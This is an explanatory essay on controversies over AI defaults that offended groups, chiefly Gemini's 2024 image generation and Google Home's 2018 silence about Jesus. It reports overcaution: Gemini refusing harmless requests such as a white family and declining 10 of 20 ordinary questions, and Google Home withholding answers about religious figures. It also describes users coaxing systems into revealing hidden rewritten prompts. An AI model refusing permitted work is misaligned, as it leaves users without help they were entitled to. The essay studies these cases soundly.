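# Public controversies over AI defaults that offended identifiable groups

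## What an AI default is and three ways of responding to people it offends

Users often give chatbots and image generators very short instructions, asking for a joke, a portrait or a paragraph about a war without saying how to treat the religion, race or politics involved. A default is what an AI system does when the user has given no instruction on the point, including which requests it accepts or refuses and how it answers them. Some defaults have caused public disputes because they offended people as members of a racial, religious, national or political group. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini answered requests for pictures of German soldiers of 1943 with images of Black and Asian people in uniform. After such disputes, the developer often changed something and gave a reason.

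A developer's published reason for changing a default may not be its real reason. It may make the change because most of its users want it, because the offended people had a fair claim to it, or because the bad press was costing money, and it could publish much the same announcement in all three cases.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the word "default" more narrowly. Its public rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists "choosing sensible defaults" among its general principles, alongside users' freedom and the reduction of harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as a "best guess" for cases where neither the user nor the developer of an app has stated a preference. Hard rules are separate, and neither the user nor the developer can override them. The wider sense of "default" is more useful for studying offence, because a user whose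 request is refused can seldom tell whether a hard rule or an adjustable preference caused the refusal.

### Five places where a default comes from

Suppose a user asks an AI system, "Tell me a joke about the Buddha and draw it as a cartoon." Five things can shape the response, two of them long before the user types anything.

The first is the training data, the text and images from which a model learns its patterns. Frazier (2026) notes that the choice of data can alter a model's outputs. If the data contain thousands of mild jokes about Jesus and only a few hostile ones about the Buddha, the model's jokes about the Buddha may well be more hostile, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

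Preference training comes next and adjusts the model towards answers that human or AI raters judge better. If raters mark down jokes about the Buddha more often than jokes about Jesus, the model will learn to decline the first and tell the second, even though no one wrote a rule saying so. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has the model critique and revise its own answers against a written "constitution" instead of relying only on human feedback, according to Fortune (2026). Written principles make the aim easier to inspect, but they don't guarantee the result. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that the model's behaviour might not always match the document.

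The system prompt is the set of instructions the developer gives the model before the user's first message. Adding one line, such as "avoid humour about religion", changes every later conversation, and the developer can delete it just as easily.

Prompt rewriting affects the cartoon because software changes the user's request before it reaches the image model, usually to add detail. "A cartoon of the Buddha" might become a paragraph that specifies his age, his dress and a respectful tone. The user may see only the finished picture and blame the image model for a detail that was added during rewriting.

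Output filters, which separately check the finished answer, come last. A filter that looks for religious figures in comic pictures could block the cartoon after the chatbot has told the joke.

From outside, a refusal looks much the same whichever of these produced it. OpenAI warns that its Model Spec describes only the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. A developer's announcement of a fix may read the same whether the developer retrained the model, which is slow but tends to last, or added a line to the system prompt, which can be removed in an afternoon.

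### Offence, harm and identifiable groups

The usual starting point on offence is the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who devotes a volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), *Offense to Others*, to the subject. For Feinberg, a harm is a wrongful setback to someone's interests, as the philosopher Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*. Offence is a disliked state of mind, such as disgust, shock, embarrassment or affront to one's beliefs. People can be harmed without knowing it, but they can't be offended without feeling it. A hiring program that marks down applicants with Buddhist names harms them even if they never find out, whereas the joke about the Buddha, on its own, causes offence.

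Feinberg still gave offence some weight. His "offence principle" holds that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, provided that the ban would probably work and that no less burdensome means would be equally effective. He compared offence to a nuisance such as a foul smell, which takes over a person's attention, and he asked readers to imagine a bus on which other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. But other reasons can outweigh the case for a ban. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) summarises his balancing test, in which a legislator considers how widely and intensely people feel the affront and how easily they could have avoided it. The legislator weighs these factors against the importance of the conduct to the person doing it, the lack of another time or place to do it, and its wider social value, including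 the value of free expression.

By that test, the joke about the Buddha looks nearly harmless, since its only witness asked for it. Yet people can also take offence at a screenshot, or at the mere news that a chatbot tells such jokes. Feinberg treated "profound offence" separately because the nuisance model fits it badly, and he was wary of using it to justify punishment. In a passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants to punish harmless, unwitnessed conduct must either apply the offence principle or tacitly appeal to legal moralism, roughly the view that the state may punish conduct merely for being immoral. He rejected legal moralism. A company that edits a chatbot punishes no one, so it needs less justification than a legislature does, but the same factors are relevant to its decision.

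The legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch object that the list leaves out the main requirement, which is that offence should count only when the conduct is also a wrong. Feinberg held that the audience's reasons for feeling affronted are irrelevant. Simester and von Hirsch counter with the example of a man in a garish Day-Glo orange tie. However many strangers hate the tie, none of them has a complaint against him, because he owes nobody a pleasant tie. Insult does qualify as a wrong, since people have a claim, grounded in human dignity, against intentionally demeaning treatment. Without the requirement of a wrong, they argue, Feinberg's principle risks "a type of aesthetic majoritarianism".

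The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot's joke may have no author who meant anything by it, and people will disagree about whether the developer did. Simpson distinguishes "raw" offence, the instant aversion, from "processed" offence, which depends on what the person takes the event to mean. A woman who sees a stranger's genitals feels much the same first shock whether the man is a flasher or an athlete whose shorts have split, but only the flasher is likely to leave her seriously troubled and wanting redress. By the same reasoning, believers who think a company chose to mock them will be angrier than those who think its software malfunctioned, which gives companies a motive to call an offensive output a mistake. Simpson's main thesis is that regulating offence may encourage the habit of taking it. He offers this as a conjecture about law, and whether concessions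 by AI companies would have the same effect is unknown.

An identifiable group consists of people who share a religion, race, nationality, caste or political side, and who refer to that trait when they complain of being offended. The trait has to exist before the dispute does, so "everyone who disliked the joke" is not such a group. The output doesn't have to attack the members directly. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) reports that Facebook once let users attack an institution, including a religion, but not its followers, so "I hate Islam" stayed up and "I hate Muslims" came down. That rule would have allowed a joke about the Buddha, even though the joke might still offend Buddhists as a group.

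### One default, three kinds of advice

Say that a chatbot tells the joke to anyone who asks. Ninety per cent of its users belong to a group that approves of this default at 95%, and the other 10% belong to a group that approves at 20%. Overall approval is then

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875,

or 87.5%, while four in five of the minority reject the default. The minority is a tenth of the users and 64% of the people who object.

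Under majoritarian logic, a developer sets the default by what most users or citizens approve, even if a minority keeps objecting, and so keeps the joke. If every member of the minority turned against the default, approval would still be 85.5%. With approval in the majority steady at 95%, a unanimously opposed minority would have to grow to about 47% of users before overall approval fell below half. This approach has some merit, because a default has to be the same for everybody and the people who like the joke lose something if it is removed. But approval figures ignore how much each person minds, and deciding by them lets a small group lose every time. The same default would score poorly on group-aware consensus, which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree.

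Under rights-based logic, a developer changes a default because it breaches a claim such as equal treatment or consent, however few people hold that claim. The developer has to find out whether the chatbot jokes about the Buddha while refusing to joke about Jesus, and neither the 87.5% nor the minority's 80% decides the matter. If it does, Buddhists have a complaint that would be just as valid if they were one user in a thousand. If it treats the Buddha and Jesus alike and the joke demeans nobody, the developer may keep the joke, even if most of the minority opposes it. Deciding which claims are real is the hard part, and offended people and developers will often disagree about it.

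Reputational logic means changing a default to limit bad publicity, lost business or political attack. It could favour either changing the default or keeping it, depending on whether a newspaper, a minister or a large customer is likely to side with the eight per cent of users who are minority members and object. Where they live also matters, because a tenth of users worldwide may be most of the users in one country. Pressure can come from business partners too. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied a 2022 change to Google's app store rules that required stricter removal of violent threats and misinformation, and found that a supplier with that kind of leverage can reshape discussion on social media platforms.

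### The paired-prompt test

Outsiders can check a claim of unequal treatment. In a paired-prompt test, they send two requests that differ only in the group named and compare the results. For example, a tester enters "Tell me a joke about the Buddha" in one new conversation and "Tell me a joke about Jesus" in another, then records whether the system refused, whether it added a warning, and how harsh the joke was.

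A paired-prompt test with one try of each request, like the two screenshots that typically start an online argument, proves very little because the same model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the system refuses the first request 70% of the time and the second 50% of the time. With ten tries of each, the standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, about as large as the gap, so the gap could easily vanish or reverse by chance. With a hundred tries of each, the standard error falls to about 7 points, and the gap is hard to dismiss as chance.

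Repeating the test doesn't solve all its problems. The two requests may not be equivalent, since religions differ over whether believers may picture or joke about a revered figure, and a developer could argue that identical treatment would then show unequal respect. A tester should also try several wordings, in case one phrase happens to trigger a filter. The test doesn't establish how permissive a system should be, because a system that refuses both jokes does as well as one that tells both. It is also of little use when the complaint is about consent, as when an image tool makes a dead man's likeness say things he never said, because there may be no second group to compare.

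### What moved social media companies

Social media companies faced similar complaints years earlier, and researchers have studied why they changed their rules. Klonick interviewed former staff and studied internal documents and archived material from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. She found a real attachment to American free-speech norms and some sense of corporate responsibility. But in her account, the companies took down obscene and violent material primarily because it threatened advertising revenue. A site that matches its users' expectations keeps them longer and sells more advertising. This makes majoritarian and reputational motives hard to separate, since a company that gives most users what they want may be doing it for the money.

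Klonick found that press coverage did not have a major role on its own, but it worked when many users acted together or a public figure became involved. Her best example is the 1972 photograph of a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked from a napalm attack. In September 2016 Facebook removed it from the page of the Norwegian author Tom Egeland, and again when a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister posted it. The editor published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on his paper's front page. Within hours Facebook admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules. A former head of content policy told Klonick that Facebook had probably removed the picture thousands of times before, and as far as she could discover, the company had never restored it for anyone less prominent.

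Companies did not always give way. In 2012 a video called *Innocence of Muslims* set off violent protests in several countries. Facebook's staff watched it, decided that it attacked a religion but not its believers, and left it up. YouTube temporarily restricted it in Libya and Egypt but kept it up elsewhere, even after the Obama administration asked the company to reconsider. The companies seem to have been applying rules more than avoiding bad press, though they set those rules themselves and the people offended did not.

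Ananny and Gillespie's *Public Platforms* describes a recurring cycle. It begins with a "public shock", an incident that draws enough criticism to become widely visible, raises doubts about the platform's basic workings and challenges its owners to act differently. People become indignant, and the company often makes an exception to its normal practice. The main example is Uber, whose software raised fares when demand rose. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, customers in New York complained of price gouging and Uber suspended the increases. In July 2014 it agreed with the state's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies, and it extended the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December, people fleeing a hostage crisis in Sydney faced fares up to four times the usual level. Uber apologised and offered refunds.

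Ananny and Gillespie see such outcries as a moral claim rather than mob anger. The claim is that in some situations a company owes people more than the market requires. They are less sure what the outcries achieve, because public anger attaches to one company and one incident and fades quickly, and companies can quietly undo an exception later. Both studies use well-chosen cases rather than a count of all complaints, so they show how such changes can happen but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

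### Signs of each logic, and three rival explanations

These findings suggest what to look for when an AI developer changes a default.

| Sign | Majoritarian logic | Rights-based logic | Reputational logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the developer cites | Surveys, ratings, usage figures | A principle, a comparison between groups, a lack of consent | The public reaction, or nothing |
| Comparable groups | Get the change if most users favour it for them too | Get the change without asking | Wait for an outcry of their own |
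| After attention fades | The change lasts as long as the majority does | The change lasts | The developer may reverse it quietly |
| Unpublicised complaints | Count as single votes | Get the same answer as famous ones | Get little or no answer |

None of these signs is conclusive. A far-sighted company might extend a fix to every comparable group to head off the next scandal, and so look principled. How a company treats unpublicised complaints is probably the most telling sign, because handling them well earns no publicity, but for the same reason outsiders rarely see it. A company can also have mixed motives. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" as one of three goals behind the Model Spec, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm.

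Sometimes none of the three logics explains a change, and the developer may instead have acted under legal compulsion. The law review article *Free Speech Is a Triangle* describes how both states and civil-society organisations press the owners of internet infrastructure to regulate speech, so the compulsion may come through a private request as well as a court order. A change limited to one country suggests a legal cause. Klonick reports that YouTube blocked videos insulting Atatürk inside Turkey, where they were illegal, but refused to remove them worldwide. Worldwide changes can have legal causes too, since Facebook removed some material everywhere to satisfy international legal demands.

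The owner's views may also explain a change to a default. This explanation becomes plausible when the change follows the owner's public statements and neither users nor customers had asked for it.

Another response is ordinary bug fixing, where the system did something that its developer never intended and would have corrected anyway. This explanation is sometimes true, but it suits the developer even when it is false. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company apologised and, according to Ananny and Gillespie, attributed the later improvement to an algorithm that was still learning, which reduced the criticism to another input. A rule published in advance makes it easier to check whether a behaviour was unintended. OpenAI says that the Model Spec helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and that it treats a mismatch between the Spec and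 the model's behaviour as a serious bug. It also says that it may resolve the mismatch by changing either one, so the claim has to be checked against the version of the Spec in force before the complaints began.

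## Gemini's images of people in 2024

Google called Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian German soldiers a mistake, but they came from a default that the company had set on purpose. The default was meant to counter image models' tendency to draw people in positions of authority as white men, which critics had complained about since at least 2022.

### Why image models keep drawing the same person

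An image model learns from captioned pictures and tends to return the most typical match for a prompt. If most of its pictures of chief executives show white men, it may draw a white man nearly every time, exaggerating the imbalance in its training data. A team led by Alexandra Sasha Luccioni found that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "director", according to href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*. At that rate, if each picture is independent of the others, a user who asks for four pictures of a CEO will get four white men about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89).

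Image generators can also reproduce stereotypes about poverty. A Washington Post investigation, described in Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, found that the prompt "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, whereas "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour every time. Filtering training pictures to clean up the data can create or amplify bias towards certain groups, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports.

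OpenAI announced a remedy for bias in DALL·E 2 on 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022). The technique operates "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", describes a person without specifying race or gender, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The technique therefore did what OpenAI wanted, but the figure doesn't show whether users liked the pictures better or whether the pictures were accurate.

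The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, so users tried to find out. One user gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words the user had not typed, such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Apparently the software was adding such words to the end of some prompts, and the image model was painting them onto the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reported the additions.

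### From a dog walker to a German soldier

A simplified version of this kind of prompt rewriting has four steps:

1. A user asks for four pictures of "a person walking a dog".
2. Software checks whether the request names a race or gender, and finds that it doesn't.
3. The software writes a longer description for each picture and adds a term such as "South Asian" or "female".
4. The image model draws the four descriptions, and the user sees four different people with dogs.

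The result fits the request, because all sorts of people walk dogs. Now suppose the user asks for "a German soldier in 1943". The check in step 2 gives the same answer, because the request names no race. The place and date imply one, but the check doesn't take them into account. If the software picks evenly among four ethnic terms, one of them "white", and does so separately for each picture, the chance of four white soldiers is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. The odds are the same for the dog walkers, but nobody objects to those pictures. The soldier and firefighter prompts both meet OpenAI's published condition for its 2022 technique, which is that the prompt does not specify race or gender.

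Nearly two years after OpenAI's announcement, a small change of wording could still switch off the diversity correction. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, UCLA researchers Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3, the successor to DALL·E 2, in March and April 2024 and could read the prompts as the system rewrote them. It expanded "a group of rich people" into a paragraph beginning with "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some diversity of skin tone. When they asked for "rich people" without "a group of", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity and the pictures mostly lacked it. Twenty requests for "a successful person" produced 20 young white men in business clothes.

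Baum and Villasenor also point out that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show different mixes of people. A rewriter therefore has to work out what the place, period and role imply before it adds anything, which is much harder than scanning for the word "white".

### Eight days in February

Google added pictures of people to Gemini at the start of February 2024. The controversy began in the week of 19 February, when a former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. His example requests included "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman". By Wednesday 21 February, other users were posting pictures of non-white Founding Fathers (Morris 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Elon Musk, who owned X and had a rival AI company, called Gemini "woke" and "racist". House Republicans shared a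 New York Post cover story about the controversy with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*.

Right-wing figures were the main promoters of the controversy, but not the only ones. Robertson quotes one person who posted the images of soldiers but still thought showing diversity was good in certain cases. She also found at least one account that used a coded antisemitic reference to assign blame.

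Google apologised on 21 February 2024 for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". It paused all images of people in Gemini on 22 February, and the next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation. On 27 February Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this completely unacceptable. In the memo, printed in full in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024), he promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

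The memo covered text as well as pictures. Gemini's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had offended people in India, and Americans were sharing its reply that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. By the time NPR published *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, the chatbot's answer was that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths.

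Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% on Monday 26 February to close at $138.75, which took about $90 billion off its market value, according to Dan-Awoh (2024), in *Alphabet, Google’s parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* cites Dow Jones data that put the loss since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, while the S&P 500 index fell 0.3%. If Alphabet had followed the index, it would have lost about $5 billion.

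Both reports attribute the fall in the share price to Gemini, which is plausible given the timing, though other news may have contributed. The share price doesn't show whether investors were worried about offended customers or because the company seemed to be falling behind in AI. The big fall came four days after the pause, so it can't have caused the pause, but it could have influenced the memo Pichai sent the following evening.

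### Three different complaints

People who were angry about Gemini were often angry about different things, and the evidence for each complaint differs.

One complaint was that Gemini refused to depict white people. Reporters checked this with something close to a paired-prompt test. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes testers asking several times for a picture of a white person. Gemini declined each time on the ground that such a picture reinforced stereotypes. It also declined to show a Black person, but offered pictures celebrating "the diversity and achievement of Black people" instead. It supplied similar pictures for Native Americans and Asians but was "hesitant" to do so for white people. One user on X got a picture of a Black family but was refused one of a white family. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation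 feature overcorrected for diversity* describes requests for a glamour shot of a couple, which worked for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African" couples but not for white ones.

Some of these pairs are not directly comparable, since "Chinese", unlike "white", can be a nationality. The two family prompts are comparable, although the results come from one user's screenshots. Taken together, the results are hard to attribute to chance, and Google did not dispute them. They also make this complaint stronger than one about a poor default, because a person who types "a white family" has already said what the picture should show.

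Gemini's explanations of its refusals deserve less weight than the refusals themselves. It told Fox that asking for a white person meant asking for "a stereotyped view of whiteness", and critics took such statements as Google's opinion. But a chatbot asked to justify a refusal will give a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one.

A second group of critics objected that Gemini falsified history. A 2025 US presidential order against "woke AI" included the same objection. Engadget asked for "America's founding fathers" and "Popes throughout the ages" and got people of colour in both roles. The fault was inconsistent, since Robertson's request for the Founding Fathers produced almost exclusively white men. But when she asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman to serve in the Senate, in 1922, was white.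 As Robertson argues, such a picture erases a real history of discrimination, which gives women and people of colour a different grievance from the one conservatives were voicing.

The images of soldiers raised a third issue because they showed Black and Asian people serving the Nazi regime, which considered both groups inferior. Most people who shared the pictures treated them as absurd. In *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*, Gilliard (2024) asks whether there is any right way for Google's AI to produce fake images of Nazis. Making the soldiers white would have satisfied critics who wanted accuracy, but it would not have resolved Gilliard's question.

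The Associated Press (2024) could not verify which prompts had produced the viral pictures of soldiers. When Robertson used a desktop computer to ask Gemini for a picture of a German soldier, it refused, but a colleague using the mobile app got a set of pictures that appeared to show a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. The fault was therefore real, but the posts on X did not show how often it occurred.

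### What Google confirmed and what users inferred

Google's fullest account is by Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He writes that Google built the feature on its Imagen 2 model and tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and may want a range when they ask for football players or a dog walker. He says that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts it mistook for sensitive ones.

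The first fault explains the soldiers and the senators, and the second explains the missing white families. They need different fixes, because correcting how the system handled history would not have stopped it from refusing "a white veterinarian with a dog", a prompt for which Raghavan says users should get exactly what they ask for.

He doesn't say what the tuning involved. It might have been preference training, a system prompt, prompt rewriting or a mixture. He also doesn't explain how the model became more cautious "over time". A released model doesn't change by itself, so he probably means successive rounds of adjustment.

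Users and journalists inferred that Gemini added hidden terms to image prompts. About two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev shared a prompt that made Gemini reveal the text it sent to the image model, and he observed that this text explicitly added ethnicities, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Someone on X got Gemini to describe a similar system, and Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) judged the description consistent with how system prompts work. Another user reportedly exposed added terms with an older trick, asking for a medieval English king holding a sign. A chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions, so none of this is conclusive alone. But the different methods gave consistent results, and OpenAI's product was known to rewrite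 prompts in this way, so Gemini probably did too.

Platformer also attributes the refusals to prompt rewriting. This is harder to accept, because a rewritten prompt normally still produces a picture, though perhaps the wrong one, and Raghavan lists the refusals as a separate fault.

### Whether the aim was sound

Margaret Mitchell, a critic of Google who founded and co-led its Ethical AI team until the company fired her, defended its aim in TIME. She argued that the developers were right to foresee that Gemini would over-represent white people in neutral or positive scenes, but wrong to treat every request as the same kind of request. In her view, they should have listed the tool's foreseeable uses, including historical scenes, and designed for each. She guesses that the staff best at such work had too little power.

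Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, gives the more commercial defence that a chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or whom they expect to see, so offering several kinds of people raises the chance that one of the pictures will suit. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told him that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably hadn't been given the resources to do it.

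Both defences support variety where the request leaves room for it, but not overriding a user who has asked for a white scientist. They also leave open what the right mix is. OpenAI wanted pictures that reflected "the diversity of the world's population", whereas Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, spoke of reflecting Google's "global user base". Those are different populations, and a request for "a Swedish woman" arguably specifies a third. "An American woman" is a fair test of the default, as Robertson notes, because the real group is diverse and a handful of invented portraits must represent all of it.

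### What a blanket instruction costs in accuracy

People picked out the soldiers because they were an extreme case, which makes them a poor guide to how much a general instruction to be diverse reduces accuracy across many historical subjects. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested DALL·E 3 and an open model, Stable Diffusion 2.0. They had wanted to include Gemini, but Google had switched off its images of people.

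The study used GPT-4o, a language model, to list historical events and the kinds of people who took part. Software retrieved Wikipedia passages on each, which GPT-4o used to label which racial or gender groups were present and which was dominant. This produced 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93% correct. The image models then drew the faces of representative participants, once from a plain request and once with each of two diversity instructions from earlier research. A program that classifies faces into seven racial groups compared the pictures with the labels.

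The table below shows DALL·E 3's results for race. The accuracy column gives the share of the seven groups that the model correctly included or left out, and the last column gives the published diversity scores converted into a number of groups.

| Request to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy | Racial groups beyond the historical number, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asking for people "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
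| Adding that anyone can hold the role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |

The instruction lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Stable Diffusion's fell less, from 63.7% to between 58.6% and 60.8%. The instructions made DALL·E 3's pictures more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases. In 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases, the pictures also became less accurate.

The paper's headline figure is much larger, a 181.66% increase in divergence from real historical diversity. It is the average of four increases for DALL·E 3, two for race (50% and 63%) and two for gender (both above 300%). The race figures are safer to rely on, because the gender increases are so large mainly due to a small starting value, and one set of gender results is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to the last decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

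Even the plain pictures were wrong on about a third of the group judgements. This may be partly because DALL·E 3 was already rewriting prompts, as Baum and Villasenor saw it do in the same year. If so, the "plain" condition included some of the treatment the study was trying to measure, and the true effect is larger than eight points. The face classifier also makes errors, and it can only judge how an invented person looks.

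Wan and colleagues also tried having a language model consult Wikipedia before writing the image prompt. This raised accuracy to between 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with no diversity instruction. Gemini lacked roughly this kind of check on context. The result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, searched in the same way. Telling the language model to think step by step helped less reliably. Sometimes it correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then produced a plan for adding women anyway.

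### Refusals in the spring and the return in August

While Gemini's images of people were paused, its text answers showed the other fault Raghavan had named. Just over five weeks into the pause, the technology site Gizmodo asked five chatbots 20 controversial questions, requesting answers of a paragraph or less. Quartz republished the results.

| Chatbot | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 |
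| ChatGPT | 3 |
| Claude | 3 |
| Meta AI | 3 |
| Grok | 0 |

ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused to answer the same three questions, about popular porn sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Gemini refused those and seven more that every other chatbot answered. It did not answer whether undocumented immigrants help the American economy or whether Donald Trump is a fascist. When the testers asked "Where is Gaza", it directed them to Google Search.

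The Quartz article suggests that Google was restricting Gemini while the controversy faded. The test can't establish that, because there was no earlier round of the same questions to compare with, the reporters chose the questions because companies would find them awkward, and they appear to have asked each one once. Still, a gap of seven questions out of 20 is large, and it is consistent with Google having decided that refusing was less risky than answering. The Associated Press had seen similar refusals on 23 February, when Gemini declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, although Google had paused pictures of people a day earlier, which may explain some of them.

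Google had hoped to resume generating images of people within weeks, but it took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, a new model, Imagen 3, would generate images of people in an early-access version for paying subscribers, starting in English. It would not produce photorealistic, identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that free users still could not generate people in October. According to Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, some of them gained the ability later, apparently in early 2025.

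None of these announcements gave results for the prompts that had started the controversy. Google mentioned better evaluation sets and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but it didn't publish how often Imagen 3 drew 1943 soldiers accurately or agreed to draw a white family. The closest thing to a figure was an estimate by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who blamed the problem mostly on a lack of thorough testing. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he said in early March that Gemini was "at least 80% better" on the cases Google had covered. Outsiders can't check that estimate without the list of cases, and it doesn't apply to the models Google has released since. Finding out whether any of those models still has the problem would take many runs of the original prompts, paired by race.

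### Why Google changed the default

Google never cited a survey or usage figures for the change. Raghavan wrote about what "you" would want from a picture of a dog walker, which sounds majoritarian, but he offered no evidence for this assumption about most users. Most users probably did want accurate soldiers and the white family they had asked for. The rights-based case is at least as good, because refusing one race what the system gives to others is unequal treatment on its face, and Pichai's memo did use the word "bias". Concern for its reputation would have led Google to the same repair, so the repair doesn't show which motive was decisive.

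The timing of Google's responses suggests that it was protecting its reputation, and that it was likely to address a group's complaint only after a public outcry about that complaint. Gostev had described the added ethnicities in a post two weeks before the pause, and Google did not visibly respond, though it may never have seen the post. Once the pictures had spread on X and Musk had joined in, Google apologized and fully paused Gemini's images of people within days. Gemini's mocked answer about Stalin also changed quickly. Meanwhile, the news site 404 Media had reported that Gemini was rejecting questions related to Palestine, and Gizmodo found it still doing so the following month.

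The length of the pause is evidence on the other side. Google could have unblocked the word "white", kept a popular feature and waited for the news to move on. Instead, it stopped Gemini from generating images of any people for half a year, long after most of the anger had passed. Google might have done this because it wanted to fix the problem properly or because it feared a second round of screenshots.

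Google's explanation was closer to a software bug, and Semafor's reporter agreed. He believed that nobody at the company had set out to make the Pope a woman, and that engineers had made errors in the software guardrails around the model. Such errors probably explain the images of soldiers, but they explain less of the affair as a whole, because Google pushed for variety deliberately and chose what to test before the launch. Mitchell's explanation is that a bias towards white people was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare" for a company still known for the gorilla label in its photo software, whereas a problem with historical context was not. If she is right, Google's concern for its reputation had shaped the default before anyone complained about it.

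## Jokes, questions and pictures about religious figures

Six years before Gemini's pictures of soldiers, Google faced a complaint that another of its products treated Christians unfairly. Both times, it responded by switching off a whole category of output. Religious complaints are harder to settle than complaints about historical accuracy, because there is often no agreed fact to correct, and what followers of one religion consider respectful may offend followers of another.

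### "Who is Jesus?"

In January 2018, owners of Google Home, a smart speaker that runs Google Assistant, noticed that it couldn't tell them who Jesus was. According to The Morung Express' *When Google Home could not recognise Jesus*, it usually replied "I'm not sure how to help you with that", although it could identify the Buddha, Muhammad and Satan. *Ask Google Home ‘Who is Jesus?’* (Maule, 2018) reported that Amazon's Alexa answered the same question from Wikipedia. Some people accused Google of having an "agenda" against Christianity, according to The Christian Post.

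On 26 January, Google wrote on Twitter that the missing answer "wasn't out of disrespect but instead to ensure respect". It explained that some of the Assistant's spoken answers came from the web, where certain topics attract vandalism and spam, and that the Assistant might not respond if Google's systems detected a risk of either. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Tell You Who Jesus or Muhammad Are Out Of Respect* gives a longer text, which adds that Google was "temporarily disabling these responses for religious figures" while it explored solutions. Questions about Muhammad then got the same reply as questions about Jesus. Brangers (2018), in *Hey Google, What About Jesus?*, tried several devices and heard "Religion can be complicated, and I'm still learning."

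The explanation is plausible. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Google's devices had already repeated inaccurate and inflammatory text from "featured snippets", the extracts shown above search results. A filter for vandalism might block answers about Jesus but not the Buddha because vandals target pages about Jesus more often. In that case, nobody at Google would have decided to treat Christianity differently, but Christians still got a worse product.

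Google made the treatment equal by removing the Assistant's working answers about other religious figures, such as the Buddha, while still giving none about Jesus. Most users are unlikely to have wanted this. But the change ended the comparison that was embarrassing Google within days, so concern for its reputation is probably the best explanation. Google may also have worried that the Assistant would read out a vandalised page about Muhammad.

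### Jokes about Hindu deities

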